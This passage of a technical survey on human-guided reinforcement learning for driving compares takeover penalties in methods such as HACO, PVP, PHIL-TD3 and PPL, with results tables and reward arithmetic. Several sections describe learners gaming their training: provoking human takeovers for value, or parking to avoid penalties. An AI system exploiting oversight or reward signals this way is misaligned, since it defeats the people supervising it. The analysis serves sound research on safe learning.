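The penalties in the first three rows are sensible. In the fourth, the penalty is zero although the human brakes and steers ten times as hard as the learner. In the last, the penalty is at its maximum although both drivers are coasting almost straight ahead and the difference between their actions would barely move the car. If either action is exactly zero, the formula is undefined and the program needs a special rule. Small actions may be fairly common at the start of a takeover, since a person who has only just pressed the paddle may not have turned the wheel yet.

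Li and colleagues chose the cosine cost because people react late. Their 30,000 training steps took about 50 minutes, or about ten steps a second, so a person who needs half a second to react intervenes five steps after the mistake. Suppose the learner swerves right towards a barrier but is already steering left when the human takes over and also steers left. A constant cost of 1 would penalise the learner for correctly steering left, whereas the cosine cost would be close to zero because the two actions agree.

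But the original swerve then goes almost unpenalized as well. With a constant cost, the takeover critic passes about $0.99^5\approx0.95$ of the penalty back to the swerve five steps earlier, and slightly more to the steps in between, where the learner made no mistake. With the cosine cost, the critic has almost no penalty to pass back. HACO therefore penalizes a mistake mainly when the learner is still making it when the human takes over.

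*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, instead spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover. The step just before the takeover loses the most, and earlier steps lose progressively less because they are less certain to have contributed. With a decay of 0.5, the last three steps might lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points, counting back from the takeover. The penalty reaches the swerve if the window is at least as long as the human's delay, but three steps would cover only 0.3 seconds at HACO's step rate.

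*Res-HIL* rewards task success and sets the takeover penalty relative to that reward so that the penalty doesn't overwhelm it. For the same reason, it penalises only the first few takeovers in each episode. This protects a beginner that needs constant help, but after those takeovers, only the task reward and an extra penalty for failed episodes give the learner a reason to avoid more.

### Results in MetaDrive and CARLA

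Li and colleagues trained HACO three times on 50 MetaDrive scenes and tested it without the guardian on 50 others. They compared it with several methods, including soft actor-critic with a crash penalty subtracted from its reward. They also ran HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression (IWR), two imitation methods that learn from human takeovers without penalizing them. IWR gives extra weight to the takeover data.

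| Driver | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Success rate in test | Safety violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Soft actor-critic, no guardian | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.73 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |

HACO matched soft actor-critic's success rate with about a thirtieth of the training steps and about a hundredth of the safety violations in training. The human drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or 28 per cent. The low number of training violations is due more to the human than to the takeover cost, since HG-DAgger had almost as few and still produced a policy that hardly ever reached its destination.

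IWR had no takeover penalty and still reached its destination in 64 per cent of its tests, so a penalty isn't necessary for learning from human takeovers. HACO did better. It also used much less human driving, because both imitation methods first needed 30,000 steps of recorded human driving to learn basic skills. However, HACO also learns from the steps the learner drives itself and accounts for the later effects of its actions, so the takeover cost may explain little of its lead over IWR. Li and colleagues ran each imitation method only once.

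HACO's takeover rate and total takeover cost per episode both fell during training, which Li and colleagues attribute to training with that cost. The supervisor may also have taken over less because watching a car for mistakes for 50 minutes is tiring, but fatigue can't explain the success rate of 0.83 without the supervisor. Li and colleagues don't report how the takeover rate changed in the version without a cost, so some of the decline may come from the proxy value, which also moves the learner towards the human's actions.

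The decline appears again in a rerun of HACO in *HAIM-DRL* (2024), though the human was still driving 30 per cent of the time after 20,000 steps. With HAIM-DRL, the human's share had fallen to 20 per cent by then, and the takeover cost was half of HACO's. *HAIM-DRL* attributes the difference to an additional term for "implicit intervention", which concerns how the car disturbs surrounding traffic. Later comparisons have also tended to find lower success rates for HACO than the original 0.83.

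In CARLA, Li and colleagues trained HACO in one town and tested it in another, using an overhead image of the road as input. After 8,000 steps, or ten minutes, it succeeded in 35 per cent of its tests. Proximal policy optimization, with a task reward and no guardian, needed 500,000 steps to reach the same success rate and had about seven times as many safety violations in the test. HACO therefore learns quickly from camera-like input too, but it still failed most of its tests and had 12 safety violations per episode. Li and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs. They also didn't vary the takeover cost in CARLA, so everything known about how to design that cost comes from MetaDrive.

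### Changing the cost

In the ablations, Li and colleagues changed the takeover cost or the human's habits and kept the rest of HACO the same. They ran each variant once, with one person supervising.

| Version | Return in test | Safety violations per episode | Success rate in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 349 ± 11 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| Rarer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 0.397 |
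| No takeover cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Constant cost of 1 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Without a takeover cost, HACO's learner headed for the edge of the road like EGPO's. Its incentive to do so was even stronger, because it earned nothing for progress and takeovers were its only source of value apart from the entropy bonus. The no-cost version is therefore close to PVP's failed preliminary experiment, which rewarded human control. The result is believable from a single run because the failure was total and is consistent with EGPO's five runs. It doesn't show that every method with a human guardian needs a takeover cost, and IWR is a counterexample.

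The result for the constant cost, which produced the parked car, is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that the car didn't move at all in the test, but its return was 23 points, and return mostly measures progress towards the destination. It also averaged 0.42 safety violations per episode. Other vehicles may have hit the parked car, but the return suggests that it crept forward at least some of the time. Either way it was useless as a driver, yet it would have looked like the best of the four versions if judged on safety alone, because it had the fewest violations.

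Reaction delay may well explain this failure, as Li and colleagues believe, but the experiment changed two things at once. A constant cost makes no allowance for late takeovers, and it is also larger on average if most of the cosine costs are well below 1. If the cosine cost averages 0.2 per takeover, for example, the constant cost is five times as large, and the learner may have stopped driving because the total penalty was too high. Testing a constant cost of 0.2 would separate the two explanations. If the car drove well, the size of the original cost was the problem, whereas if it still parked, the problem was that the cost didn't vary.

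There seems to be no published sweep of HACO's cost weight either. Li and colleagues kept it at one. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which adds physical knowledge to the human's guidance, reused the whole design: the cosine formula, the cost applied only at the first step of a takeover, and the takeover critic. A sweep of five weights with three runs each, at 50 minutes a run, would need only 12.5 hours of supervision, which the same person could spread over a week or two. The weight on the human's actions would have to stay fixed at 10, because otherwise the effective penalty for a takeover would change along with the proxy value.

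In the remaining ablation, the human took over less often and drove for longer each time, and success fell from 0.83 to 0.397. Li and colleagues conclude that HACO works better with dense takeovers, which give the learner more frequent costs. A cost applied only at the onset does penalise long takeovers lightly, but the change also affected the demonstrations. In a long takeover, the human mostly drives normally on easy road, while ten short ones cover ten different mistakes and let the learner practise after each correction. The result supports short, frequent takeovers in practice, but it can't show how much of the drop came from the sparser cost. Applying the cost at every step of the same long takeovers would help to separate the two effects.

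### Cautious drivers

HACO's learners drove slowly and often yielded at junctions where other policies would have gone ahead. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the human, who usually intervenes by slowing the car. Training raises the proxy value of whatever the human does in a takeover, so the learner learns to brake too. If this explanation is right, the takeover cost does not cause the caution, and a supervisor who steered around trouble at speed would train a less cautious policy.

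This is plausible, and the returns fit it. The test reward includes a bonus for speed. HACO scored 349, close to the 358 scored by the human expert who taught it. Soft actor-critic, the faster policy, scored 387 with nearly the same success rate as HACO.

The takeover cost could still contribute to the slow driving. A slow car gives a nervous supervisor fewer reasons to take over, so the cost favours slow driving even if the supervisor never brakes. The constant-cost run also suggests that the cost matters, since a flat and probably larger cost produced the most cautious policy. Both explanations predict slow driving in the version Li and colleagues tested, and only a run with a smaller cost or a differently trained supervisor could distinguish them.

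### A constant penalty alongside a task reward

In 2021, Wu and colleagues used a constant takeover penalty, and their policies learned to drive. Their method, PHIL-TD3, keeps a task reward and also trains the policy to copy the human's corrections. In one CARLA task the learner controlled the pedals during an unprotected left turn, and in the other it steered through congested motorway traffic. Finishing earned 10 points and a crash subtracted 10. Wu and colleagues also set the takeover penalty to 10 points and applied it only when a takeover began.

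The left-turn reward helps explain why such a penalty didn't keep the car parked. At every step the learner also loses the difference between its speed and a target of 5 metres per second. As printed, this takes 5 points per step from a stationary car, so the penalty for a takeover equals that for standing still for two steps, or 0.2 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.95, a car that stood still indefinitely would lose a discounted total of 100 points, equal to ten takeovers. In the motorway task another program controlled the speed, so the learner couldn't park. HACO has neither safeguard, because its learner has no task reward and standing still carries no penalty unless the human objects.

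However, the published algorithm assigns the penalty to the wrong action. When a takeover begins, it subtracts 10 from the reward and stores the result with the human's action. This does limited damage to the policy because PHIL-TD3 copies human actions directly, without using the critic for those records. Once the learner has copied the correction, the critic's value estimate includes a loss of 10 whenever the car gets into that position, which trains the learner to avoid it. Avoiding the position is useful if getting there was a mistake, but harmful if every route to the destination passes through it.

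The misplaced charge also interferes with the method's main innovation, which is to replay the most useful human actions more often. Part of a record's priority is

$$\exp\big[Q(s,a_G)-Q(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

so a human action counts for more if the critic prefers it to the learner's own choice. If the penalty lowers the first value by 10 and leaves the second alone, this part shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. The first human action of each takeover would then lose nearly all of this extra priority. A neural critic would probably lower both values to some extent, so the real effect should be smaller.

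Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the human always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable. They build on a known result about *potential-based shaping*. If every state has a score $\Phi$, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward doesn't change which policy is best, because the learner gets back on leaving a bad state whatever it lost on entering. They give unacceptable states a score of $-10/\gamma$ and all others zero, so entering an unacceptable state subtracts exactly 10 from the reward.

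By the same formula, the car should get back about 10.5 points when it returns to an acceptable state, but the proof leaves these points out and PHIL-TD3 never awards them. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one route earns 15 points with one takeover and another earns 8 with none. The first is better without a penalty, but a penalty of 10 reduces it to 5 and makes the second better. Wu and colleagues themselves doubt the theorem's assumption that human judgement is constant, since people get tired, differ from each other and can't assess every image accurately.

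The theorem's guarantee would in any case be unsuitable for a takeover penalty, which can reduce reliance on the guardian in the long run only if it changes the best policy. If provoking the guardian were the best policy before the penalty, a term that preserves the best policy would leave it the best afterwards.

The experiments give little evidence about the penalty's size or effect. Wu and colleagues removed the penalty in one ablation and concluded that it helps, but they support this only with training curves. They found prioritised replay more important. The two older human-guided methods in their comparison also penalised takeovers, so PHIL-TD3's advantage over them must come from something else. To make the runs comparable, they replaced the human during training with a model that imitates one and takes over under fixed conditions. This removes much of the irregular timing that Li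 and colleagues blamed for the failure of their constant cost.

A test with bad demonstrations had a similar limitation. Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the model's actions with random ones but kept the takeover conditions the same. The distance PHIL-TD3 drove before failing hardly changed. It fell by 2.1 per cent for the older method that also copies the human and rose by 3.6 per cent for the one that doesn't. Poor driving during takeovers evidently did little harm in these tasks, but the penalties still came at the right moments.

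*Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses nearly the same method, combining a task reward with a constant penalty at the moment of takeover. It also assumes that people take over only when the learner is driving badly.

A related project by the same group did use real people throughout. Its method, Hug-DRL, has no takeover term in the reward given in the preprint, *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021). In the journal version, Wu, Huang and Hu (2023) compared it with two methods that do penalise takeovers. Ten licensed drivers guided all three without knowing which was which. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods also differ in how they learn from the human's actions. One of the penalised methods gives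 human guidance a fixed weight in training the policy, and the other doesn't train the policy on it directly. The study's reward-shaping ablation doesn't isolate the effect either, because it counts both penalised methods as having no shaping, and so must refer to other terms in the reward.

The Hug-DRL experiments include another possible remedy for reliance. In the intermittent mode, people could take over in only 30 of every 100 episodes, and the researchers switched off their screens for the rest. A learner that relied on takeovers would crash in most of the other 70, and a crash ended the episode. This created an incentive to drive properly without a takeover penalty, but the method only works where crashes are harmless, as in a simulator.

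In a separate fine-tuning experiment, fifteen new participants could intervene in the first 10 episodes, and the learner then drove 20 more alone. This design measures reliance on the guardian directly because it compares the same policy's driving just before and just after the guardian leaves.

The equipment in these experiments also affected what counted as a takeover. Control passed to the human when the steering wheel turned by more than five degrees, and returned to the learner once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. If a driver held the wheel steady through a long bend, control could return to the learner halfway and the driver would have to take over again, so one correction would count as two takeovers. A penalty applied at the start of each takeover would then penalize the learner twice for the same mistake.

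## Experiments with a human guardian and no separate cost

HACO's learner failed completely without its takeover cost, and it also failed with a badly designed one. Proxy value propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues presented in 2023, has no takeover cost, takeover critic, penalty multiplier or task reward. Its only takeover penalty is the low value that training gives to each rejected action.

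### How PVP trains the learner

A person watches the simulated car and holds down a button to take over. The program stores the steps that the learner drives in one buffer and the takeover steps in another. Each takeover record holds both the human's action $a_G$ and the learner's rejected proposal $a_L$. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws half of its batch from each buffer.
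2. In the takeover records, it moves the value of the human's action towards $+1$ and the value of the rejected action towards $-1$.
3. In all records, it moves the value of the executed action towards 0.99 times the value of the next action. No reward enters this step.
4. It adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to minimising

$$I\Big[\big(Q(s,a_G)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_L)+1\big)^2\Big]+\big(Q(s,\hat a)-\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)^2,\qquad \gamma=0.99.$$

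The printed formula uses the highest-valued next action instead of $\pi(s')$. Because no program can search every steering angle, the driving version relies on TD3, an off-policy algorithm that uses the learner's chosen action instead.

The equal sampling in step 1 matters because takeovers become rare as the learner improves. If takeovers make up 5 per cent of the stored steps, an ordinary batch of 100 records contains about five of them, while a PVP batch of the same size always contains 50. Peng and colleagues give the example of setting off from a standstill, which lasts only a moment in each episode. Because it is so brief, the learner sometimes lost the ability to do it without equal sampling, even after a person had demonstrated it several times.

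Multiplying out the two label terms shows how PVP relates to HACO:

$$Q(s,a_G)^2+Q(s,a_L)^2+2+2\big[Q(s,a_L)-Q(s,a_G)\big].$$

The bracket is the same one that HACO uses to favour the human's action, and the squares keep the values bounded. This bound may be why PVP needs no separate cost. With HACO's published settings, each step of human driving adds about 5 to the value. Once the learner copies the human, a takeover of 20 steps can add about 91 to the state where it begins, and HACO needs its takeover cost to offset this incentive. In PVP a takeover is never worth more than about 1, however long it lasts. When Peng and colleagues replaced the bounded labels with an unbounded loss in CARLA, success fell from 0.73 to 0.27 and the learned values became much larger.

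### Why a reward for human control failed

In Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, a reward of $+1$ for every step under human control only led the learner to keep misbehaving. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. A takeover of 20 steps earns a discounted total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{19}0.99^t\approx 18.2,$$

and almost all of that can pass back to the swerve that caused it. Permanent human control is worth 100, the most that any policy can earn. A learner that drives perfectly by itself earns nothing. Peng and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, but under such a reward bad driving really is the best policy.

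### What a takeover does to the state before it

PVP's labels apply only during takeovers, so the action just before one gets its value entirely from temporal-difference learning. Suppose the learner follows a lorry too closely. The human lets this pass in state $s_0$ but takes over one step later, in state $s_1$, where the learner proposes to keep its speed and the human brakes. Training moves the value of following too closely towards

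$$0.99\;Q\big(s_1,\pi(s_1)\big),$$

which depends on what the learner would now do in $s_1$.

| Learner's choice in $s_1$ | Value of that choice | Value passed back to following too closely |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed, which the human rejected | −1 | −0.99 |
| Brake, as the human did | About 0.5 to 1 | About 0.5 to 0.99 |

The second row gives a range because two terms of the loss affect the value of the human's action. The label pulls it towards 1, while temporal-difference learning pulls it towards the value of what follows. If the two terms have equal weight and the rest of the drive has a value of 0, the action's value settles at 0.5. If the human keeps driving for a long time, the later steps also have high values, so the action's value comes close to 1.

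Early in training, the penalty also lowers the value of actions before the takeover. An action ten steps earlier gets a value of about −0.90, which discourages the learner from getting close to the lorry. Once the learner has learned to brake, the same stored record gives that earlier action a positive value. A drive with no labelled steps ahead is worth zero, because PVP has no reward. Following the lorry closely and then braking well therefore scores higher than never getting close.

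These equations imply that PVP permanently discourages only the wrong action in a takeover state. It discourages entering the state only until the learner has learned the correction, and after that it may make the state attractive. With the maximum in the printed formula, PVP would stop discouraging entry sooner, once the critic had learned the $+1$ label.

This effect is derived rather than experimentally observed, and two features of the experiments probably weaken it. A human who notices the pattern can take over earlier, which assigns $-1$ to following too closely. The protocol also advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely themselves, which gives ordinary driving some $+1$ labels.

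The fading deterrent is useful at a junction that the car can't avoid, since a learner that has mastered the junction need not keep avoiding it. *RLIF* instead keeps the negative reward for the step before the takeover in the stored data, which seems better for close following, where the aim is to avoid the situation altogether. Whether the attraction is real could be tested by counting how often a trained PVP learner returns to the places of its old takeovers when it drives without a guardian.

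### The MetaDrive comparison

The main comparison by Peng and colleagues included HACO and the two imitation methods, HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression (IWR). People controlled the car with a keyboard. The learners trained on 50 scenes and then drove 50 others without a guardian.

| Method | Training steps | Takeover rate | Training crashes | Success rate in test | Crashes per test episode |
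|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 0.37 | 77 ± 9 | 0.857 ± 0.04 | 0.90 |
| PVP with task reward added | 40,000 | 0.32 | 30 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| PVP without temporal-difference learning | 40,500 | 0.34 | 70 | 0.220 | 1.28 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 0.48 | 130 | 0.139 | 1.65 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 0.79 | 52 | 0.465 | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 0.76 | 56 | 0.045 | 1.98 |

PVP had by far the best success rate of the four methods and the lowest takeover rate. Both imitation methods had fewer training crashes than PVP, probably because people did most of the driving for those methods. A person driving alone with the keyboard crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 1.2 for IWR and 1.9 for PVP.

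The takeover rates of the imitation methods are probably misleading. Both methods usually start from about 30,000 steps of recorded human driving. If Peng and colleagues counted those steps here, the human drove only 5,800 of IWR's other 15,000 steps, or 39 per cent, which is close to PVP's 37 per cent. IWR's rate of 0.79 would then mostly reflect its recorded demonstrations rather than how much its learner relied on the human.

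Without temporal-difference learning, the takeover rate was about the same but the success rate fell to 0.220, so labelling the takeover steps alone isn't enough to teach driving.

HACO's result is much harder to explain. Li and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.83 with 30,000 steps, and the two research teams share members, so unfamiliarity with the method probably isn't the cause. The control device explains part of the difference.

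| Device | PVP takeover rate | PVP success | HACO takeover rate | HACO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.26 | 0.808 | 0.53 | 0.355 |
| Gamepad | 0.19 | 0.920 | 0.71 | 0.000 |
| Keyboard | 0.37 | 0.857 | 0.48 | 0.139 |

People tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it goes. Peng and colleagues argue that such extreme actions harm HACO, which has no limit on its values. They describe HACO's result with a steering wheel as good, but it is less than half the figure Li and colleagues originally reported, also with a wheel.

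A change of settings may account for some of the rest. HACO originally gave a weight of 10 to the loss that favours the human's action. For their rerun, Peng and colleagues list a weight of 1.0 for what appears to be the same quantity. If so, the rerun tested HACO with a takeover cost about ten times as heavy relative to its proxy value, which could well produce an overly cautious policy. In the rerun, HACO's test return with the keyboard was only 143, against 349 in the original study.

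The device table also shows that the takeover rate depends on more than the learner. PVP's rate was twice as high with a keyboard as with a gamepad, although success was similar. Success is an incomplete measure too. With the wheel, PVP's learner crashed slightly more often per test episode than HACO's (1.54 times against 1.45), perhaps because it drove further before the episode ended.

### Fewer takeovers with worse driving

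In the main CARLA comparison, each human-guided method trained for 24,000 steps, and the learners were tested in the town where they had trained. The table includes several modified versions of PVP and HACO.

| Version | Steps driven by the human | Success rate in test |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| PVP without equal sampling | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| PVP without the learner's own driving data | 4,200 | 0.33 |
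| PVP with task reward added | 4,400 | 0.47 |
| PVP with a stochastic learner | 12,300 | 0.20 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 0.40 |
| HACO with a deterministic learner | 5,100 | 0.20 |

The version of PVP without equal sampling used the least human driving, but its learner reached the destination in only a third of tests. Full PVP used more than twice as much human driving and succeeded in 73 per cent of tests. Choosing between the two by takeovers alone would therefore select the worse policy. HACO also used less human driving than full PVP and performed worse.

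Peng and colleagues don't explain why the weaker versions needed so few takeovers. The count depends partly on the human, who may stop correcting a learner that doesn't respond or may tolerate a slow car that is in no danger. A low count can also mean the learner received too little instruction.

The last two changes in the table matter for comparisons with HACO, because HACO's learner is stochastic and PVP's is deterministic. Participants said that stochastic learners swerved back and forth and were tiring to supervise. Making PVP stochastic nearly doubled the human driving and cut success to 0.20, half of HACO's 0.40. With deterministic learners, PVP scored 0.73 and HACO 0.20. PVP's lead in CARLA therefore depends on the kind of learner and can't be due to its labels alone.

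These comparisons have other weaknesses. Among the human-guided results, only full PVP has a reported spread, so the others probably come from single runs. The CARLA success rates are all rounded multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 test drives. If so, the rates of 0.33 and 0.73 represent five and eleven successes.

Peng and colleagues also tested several saved versions of each learner, called checkpoints, and reported only the best, which inflates all the absolute scores. For example, if a learner's true success rate were 0.50 and each of ten checkpoints had 15 test drives, the best of the ten would score about 0.70 on average. The method is the same for every learner, so it doesn't directly favour PVP.

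Only five people took part, all students aged 20 to 30 with driving licences and video game experience. They practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes, and the researchers randomised the order of the methods. Afterwards the participants rated each method out of 5, with a higher stress score meaning less stress.

| Method | Follows the person's intentions | Performance | Stress |
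|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

PVP came first in every column, but its lead over IWR on stress is smaller than the spread of the answers. HACO's low score fits the complaints about swerving and suggests that some of HACO's takeovers were reactions to a jittery ride rather than to dangerous driving.

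PVP also learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* in a run of 20,000 steps, of which a human drove 1,200. That experiment included no other human-guided method.

### Later tests of PVP

PVP has held up better than HACO in later work. In *From Learning to Mastery*, three runs of PVP in MetaDrive with a steering wheel averaged a success rate of 0.80. People drove 15,700 of the 50,000 steps, or 31 per cent, and there were about 34 crashes in training. IWR reached 0.70 and HG-DAgger 0.30, each apparently in one run.

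The paper's method keeps the labels of $+1$ and $-1$ but trains a critic that estimates a range of values for each action instead of a single number. It scored 0.83 ± 0.05 for success against PVP's 0.80 ± 0.03, which is not a clear improvement, but it had fewer crashes in the test, 0.31 per episode against 0.65.

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports almost the same success rate for PVP, 0.81. This isn't independent confirmation, because the paper's figures for IWR, HG-DAgger and the new kind of critic are identical to those in *From Learning to Mastery*. Its figure for PVP's crashes in the test, 0.898 ± 0.15, is also identical to the original keyboard result, even though people used a steering wheel.

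In that paper, a second policy started as a copy of the one trained with human help and practised for another 950,000 steps without the human, using a task reward. Its success rate rose from 0.83 to 0.91. In one illustrated traffic jam, the original policy slowed down and waited, while the second accelerated and overtook.

Neither policy had a separate takeover cost, so the example somewhat supports Li and colleagues' explanation that cautious driving comes from imitating people who brake. But it is only one scene, and the $-1$ labels may also have discouraged overtaking.

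Takeover rates don't measure the effort of watching. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) counts every step of PVP's training as expert-involved, because the expert has to monitor all of it. By that measure, the keyboard run took 40,000 steps of the person's attention, or about 67 minutes, although the person drove for only 14,600 steps. A penalty that lowers the takeover rate saves little of this time unless the person can stop watching.

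### Preferences over predicted states

Temporal-difference learning carries PVP's labels back to the actions that led to a takeover. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* extends the takeover forward, to states the car would have reached if nobody had intervened. A person who steps in early keeps the car out of danger, so the training data contains few of the dangerous states that the learner may enter once the guardian has gone.

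In predictive preference learning (PPL), the program predicts the car's path once a second, assuming that the learner repeats its proposed action for ten steps. It draws this path on the screen, and the human decides whether to take over for the next second. At each step of a takeover, the program also predicts the next $L$ states that the learner's proposal would produce. For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a preference for the human's action over the learner's.

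Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a parked van, the learner proposes to carry on, and the human brakes. With $L=4$ and ten steps per second, the program stores "braking is better than carrying on" for the car's current position and for positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres ahead.

Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_G\mid\tilde s)}{\pi(a_L\mid\tilde s)}\right),$$

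where $\tilde s$ is a stored state, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A second loss trains the policy to imitate the human in the states that the car really visited. PPL has no critic and no reward, so its learner has nothing to gain from provoking a takeover.

The predicted states need a compromise. The human chose an action for the car's real position, and a gentle turn that is sufficient 8 metres from the van may be too weak at 4 metres. A longer horizon $L$ covers more of the states that an unguarded learner would visit, but its labels are less accurate. The paper expresses this as a bound on how far the learner's return falls short of the human's:

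$$\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\log 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures the inaccuracy of the labels and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ the mismatch between the labelled states and those the learner visits alone. $U$ is the largest difference in value between two actions, $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, and $M$ limits how strongly either policy prefers one action to another.

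The bound explains the compromise but guarantees little. The square root stands in for a distance between two policies, and that distance can't exceed 1. With $\beta=0.1$ and no training error, the square root exceeds 1 once $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is above about 0.07, even if $M$ is zero.

The results of the horizon experiment are consistent with the reasoning. In MetaDrive, success rose as the horizon $L$ increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With $L$ between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. A longer horizon makes each takeover count against the rejected action in more states, so varying $L$ is the closest thing to a sweep of penalty strength for these methods, and a moderate setting worked best. But a longer horizon also promotes the human's action in more states, which may explain some of the effect.

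Other ablations separate the two influences better. They used a trained policy as guardian and 10,000 training steps.

| Version of PPL | Steps driven by the guardian | Success rate in test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,800 | 0.81 |
| No preferences, imitation only | 2,000 | 0.42 |
| Imitation in the predicted states too, ignoring rejected actions | 1,900 | 0.36 |
| Random actions in place of the rejected ones | 2,300 | 0.38 |
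| Preferences only, no imitation | 5,800 | 0.04 |

Success fell by half when training ignored the rejected actions or replaced them with random ones. This is good evidence that discouraging the specific action that led to a takeover improves driving. But the takeover rate varied little across the first four versions, in which the guardian drove between 18 and 23 per cent of the time. Without imitation, the policy learned almost nothing from the preferences.

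### PVP and HACO with people and with a trained guardian

The PPL study also reran PVP and HACO in MetaDrive, with human participants in one set of runs and a trained policy replacing them in another.

| Method | Takeover rate, human | Success, human | Takeover rate, trained policy | Success, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 0.29 | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |
| PVP | 0.49 | 0.46 ± 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
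| HACO | 0.63 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.36 ± 0.15 |

All runs lasted 10,000 steps, except that PPL needed only 6,000 when the guardian was a trained policy. PVP beat HACO with both kinds of guardian. With the trained policy as guardian, PVP's learner succeeded much more often than HACO's, but their takeover rates were nearly equal.

The human guardian drove better than the trained policy, with a success rate of 0.95 against 0.83, but HACO's learners did far better with the trained policy as guardian. Timing is a plausible reason, because the trained policy applies the same rule to every predicted path, while people react late and inconsistently. HACO's cost depends on comparing the two actions at the first moment of a takeover, so irregular timing should affect it particularly badly. The two guardians also differ in how they drive, so the experiment can't confirm that timing is the cause.

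The conditions suited PPL better than the older methods. The researchers fixed the decision interval at ten steps for every interactive method, so each takeover lasted at least a second, and HACO had done worse with long takeovers in its own ablation. The runs were also a third as long as HACO's original training and a quarter as long as PVP's. The results show that PPL learns faster, but PVP's final performance may be just as good, since it reached 0.857 after 40,000 steps in the earlier keyboard experiment.

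In a simulated task of fitting a metal ring over a peg, again with a trained guardian, PPL used 48,000 steps of help out of 200,000 and PVP used 49,000. PPL's learner succeeded in 51 per cent of its tests and PVP's in 35 per cent. HACO used 77,000 steps of help, and its learner succeeded in 15 per cent.

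## Experiments with rule-based guardians and varied penalties

Human guardians take over late and inconsistently, so when a takeover penalty fails, it is hard to know whether its size or its timing was wrong. A rule-based guardian has no reaction delay and acts consistently. It checks every proposed action against a fixed safety condition and changes the action only if the check fails. Engineers call it a safety filter, a shield or *run-time assurance*, depending on the field.

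For a car, the condition might be that it can always stop before reaching the vehicle in front. At each step, the program predicts where the proposed acceleration would put the car and checks whether full braking from there would still avoid a collision. If so, the car executes the proposal. If not, a guardian of the backup type switches to a separate controller that brakes. A guardian of the correcting type instead finds the safe action closest to the proposal:

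$$a_G=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\lVert a-a_L\rVert .$$

Both types check the proposed action, unlike the distance-based switch in EGPO's ablation, which responded to the car's position.

### Why rejected actions look alike

A guardian that replaces unsafe actions also removes information about them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this out for a guardian whose replacement depends only on the state. Every rejected proposal then leads to the same distribution of next states and the same expected reward $r_G(s)$, so all rejected proposals have the same value:

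$$Q(s,a_L)=r_G(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

The proposal $a_L$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so if the program stores proposals and adds no penalty, the learner can't distinguish a slightly unsafe action from a terrible one.

A correcting guardian can have the same effect. Suppose acceleration ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and the guardian accepts only values of −0.4 or lower behind a slow lorry. Suppose also that braking at −0.4 is worth 10 points.

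| Proposal | Executed | Value without a penalty | Value with a constant penalty of 1 | Value with the squared correction as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | 10 | 9 | 9.99 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 10 | 9 | 9.64 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 10 | 9 | 8.31 |

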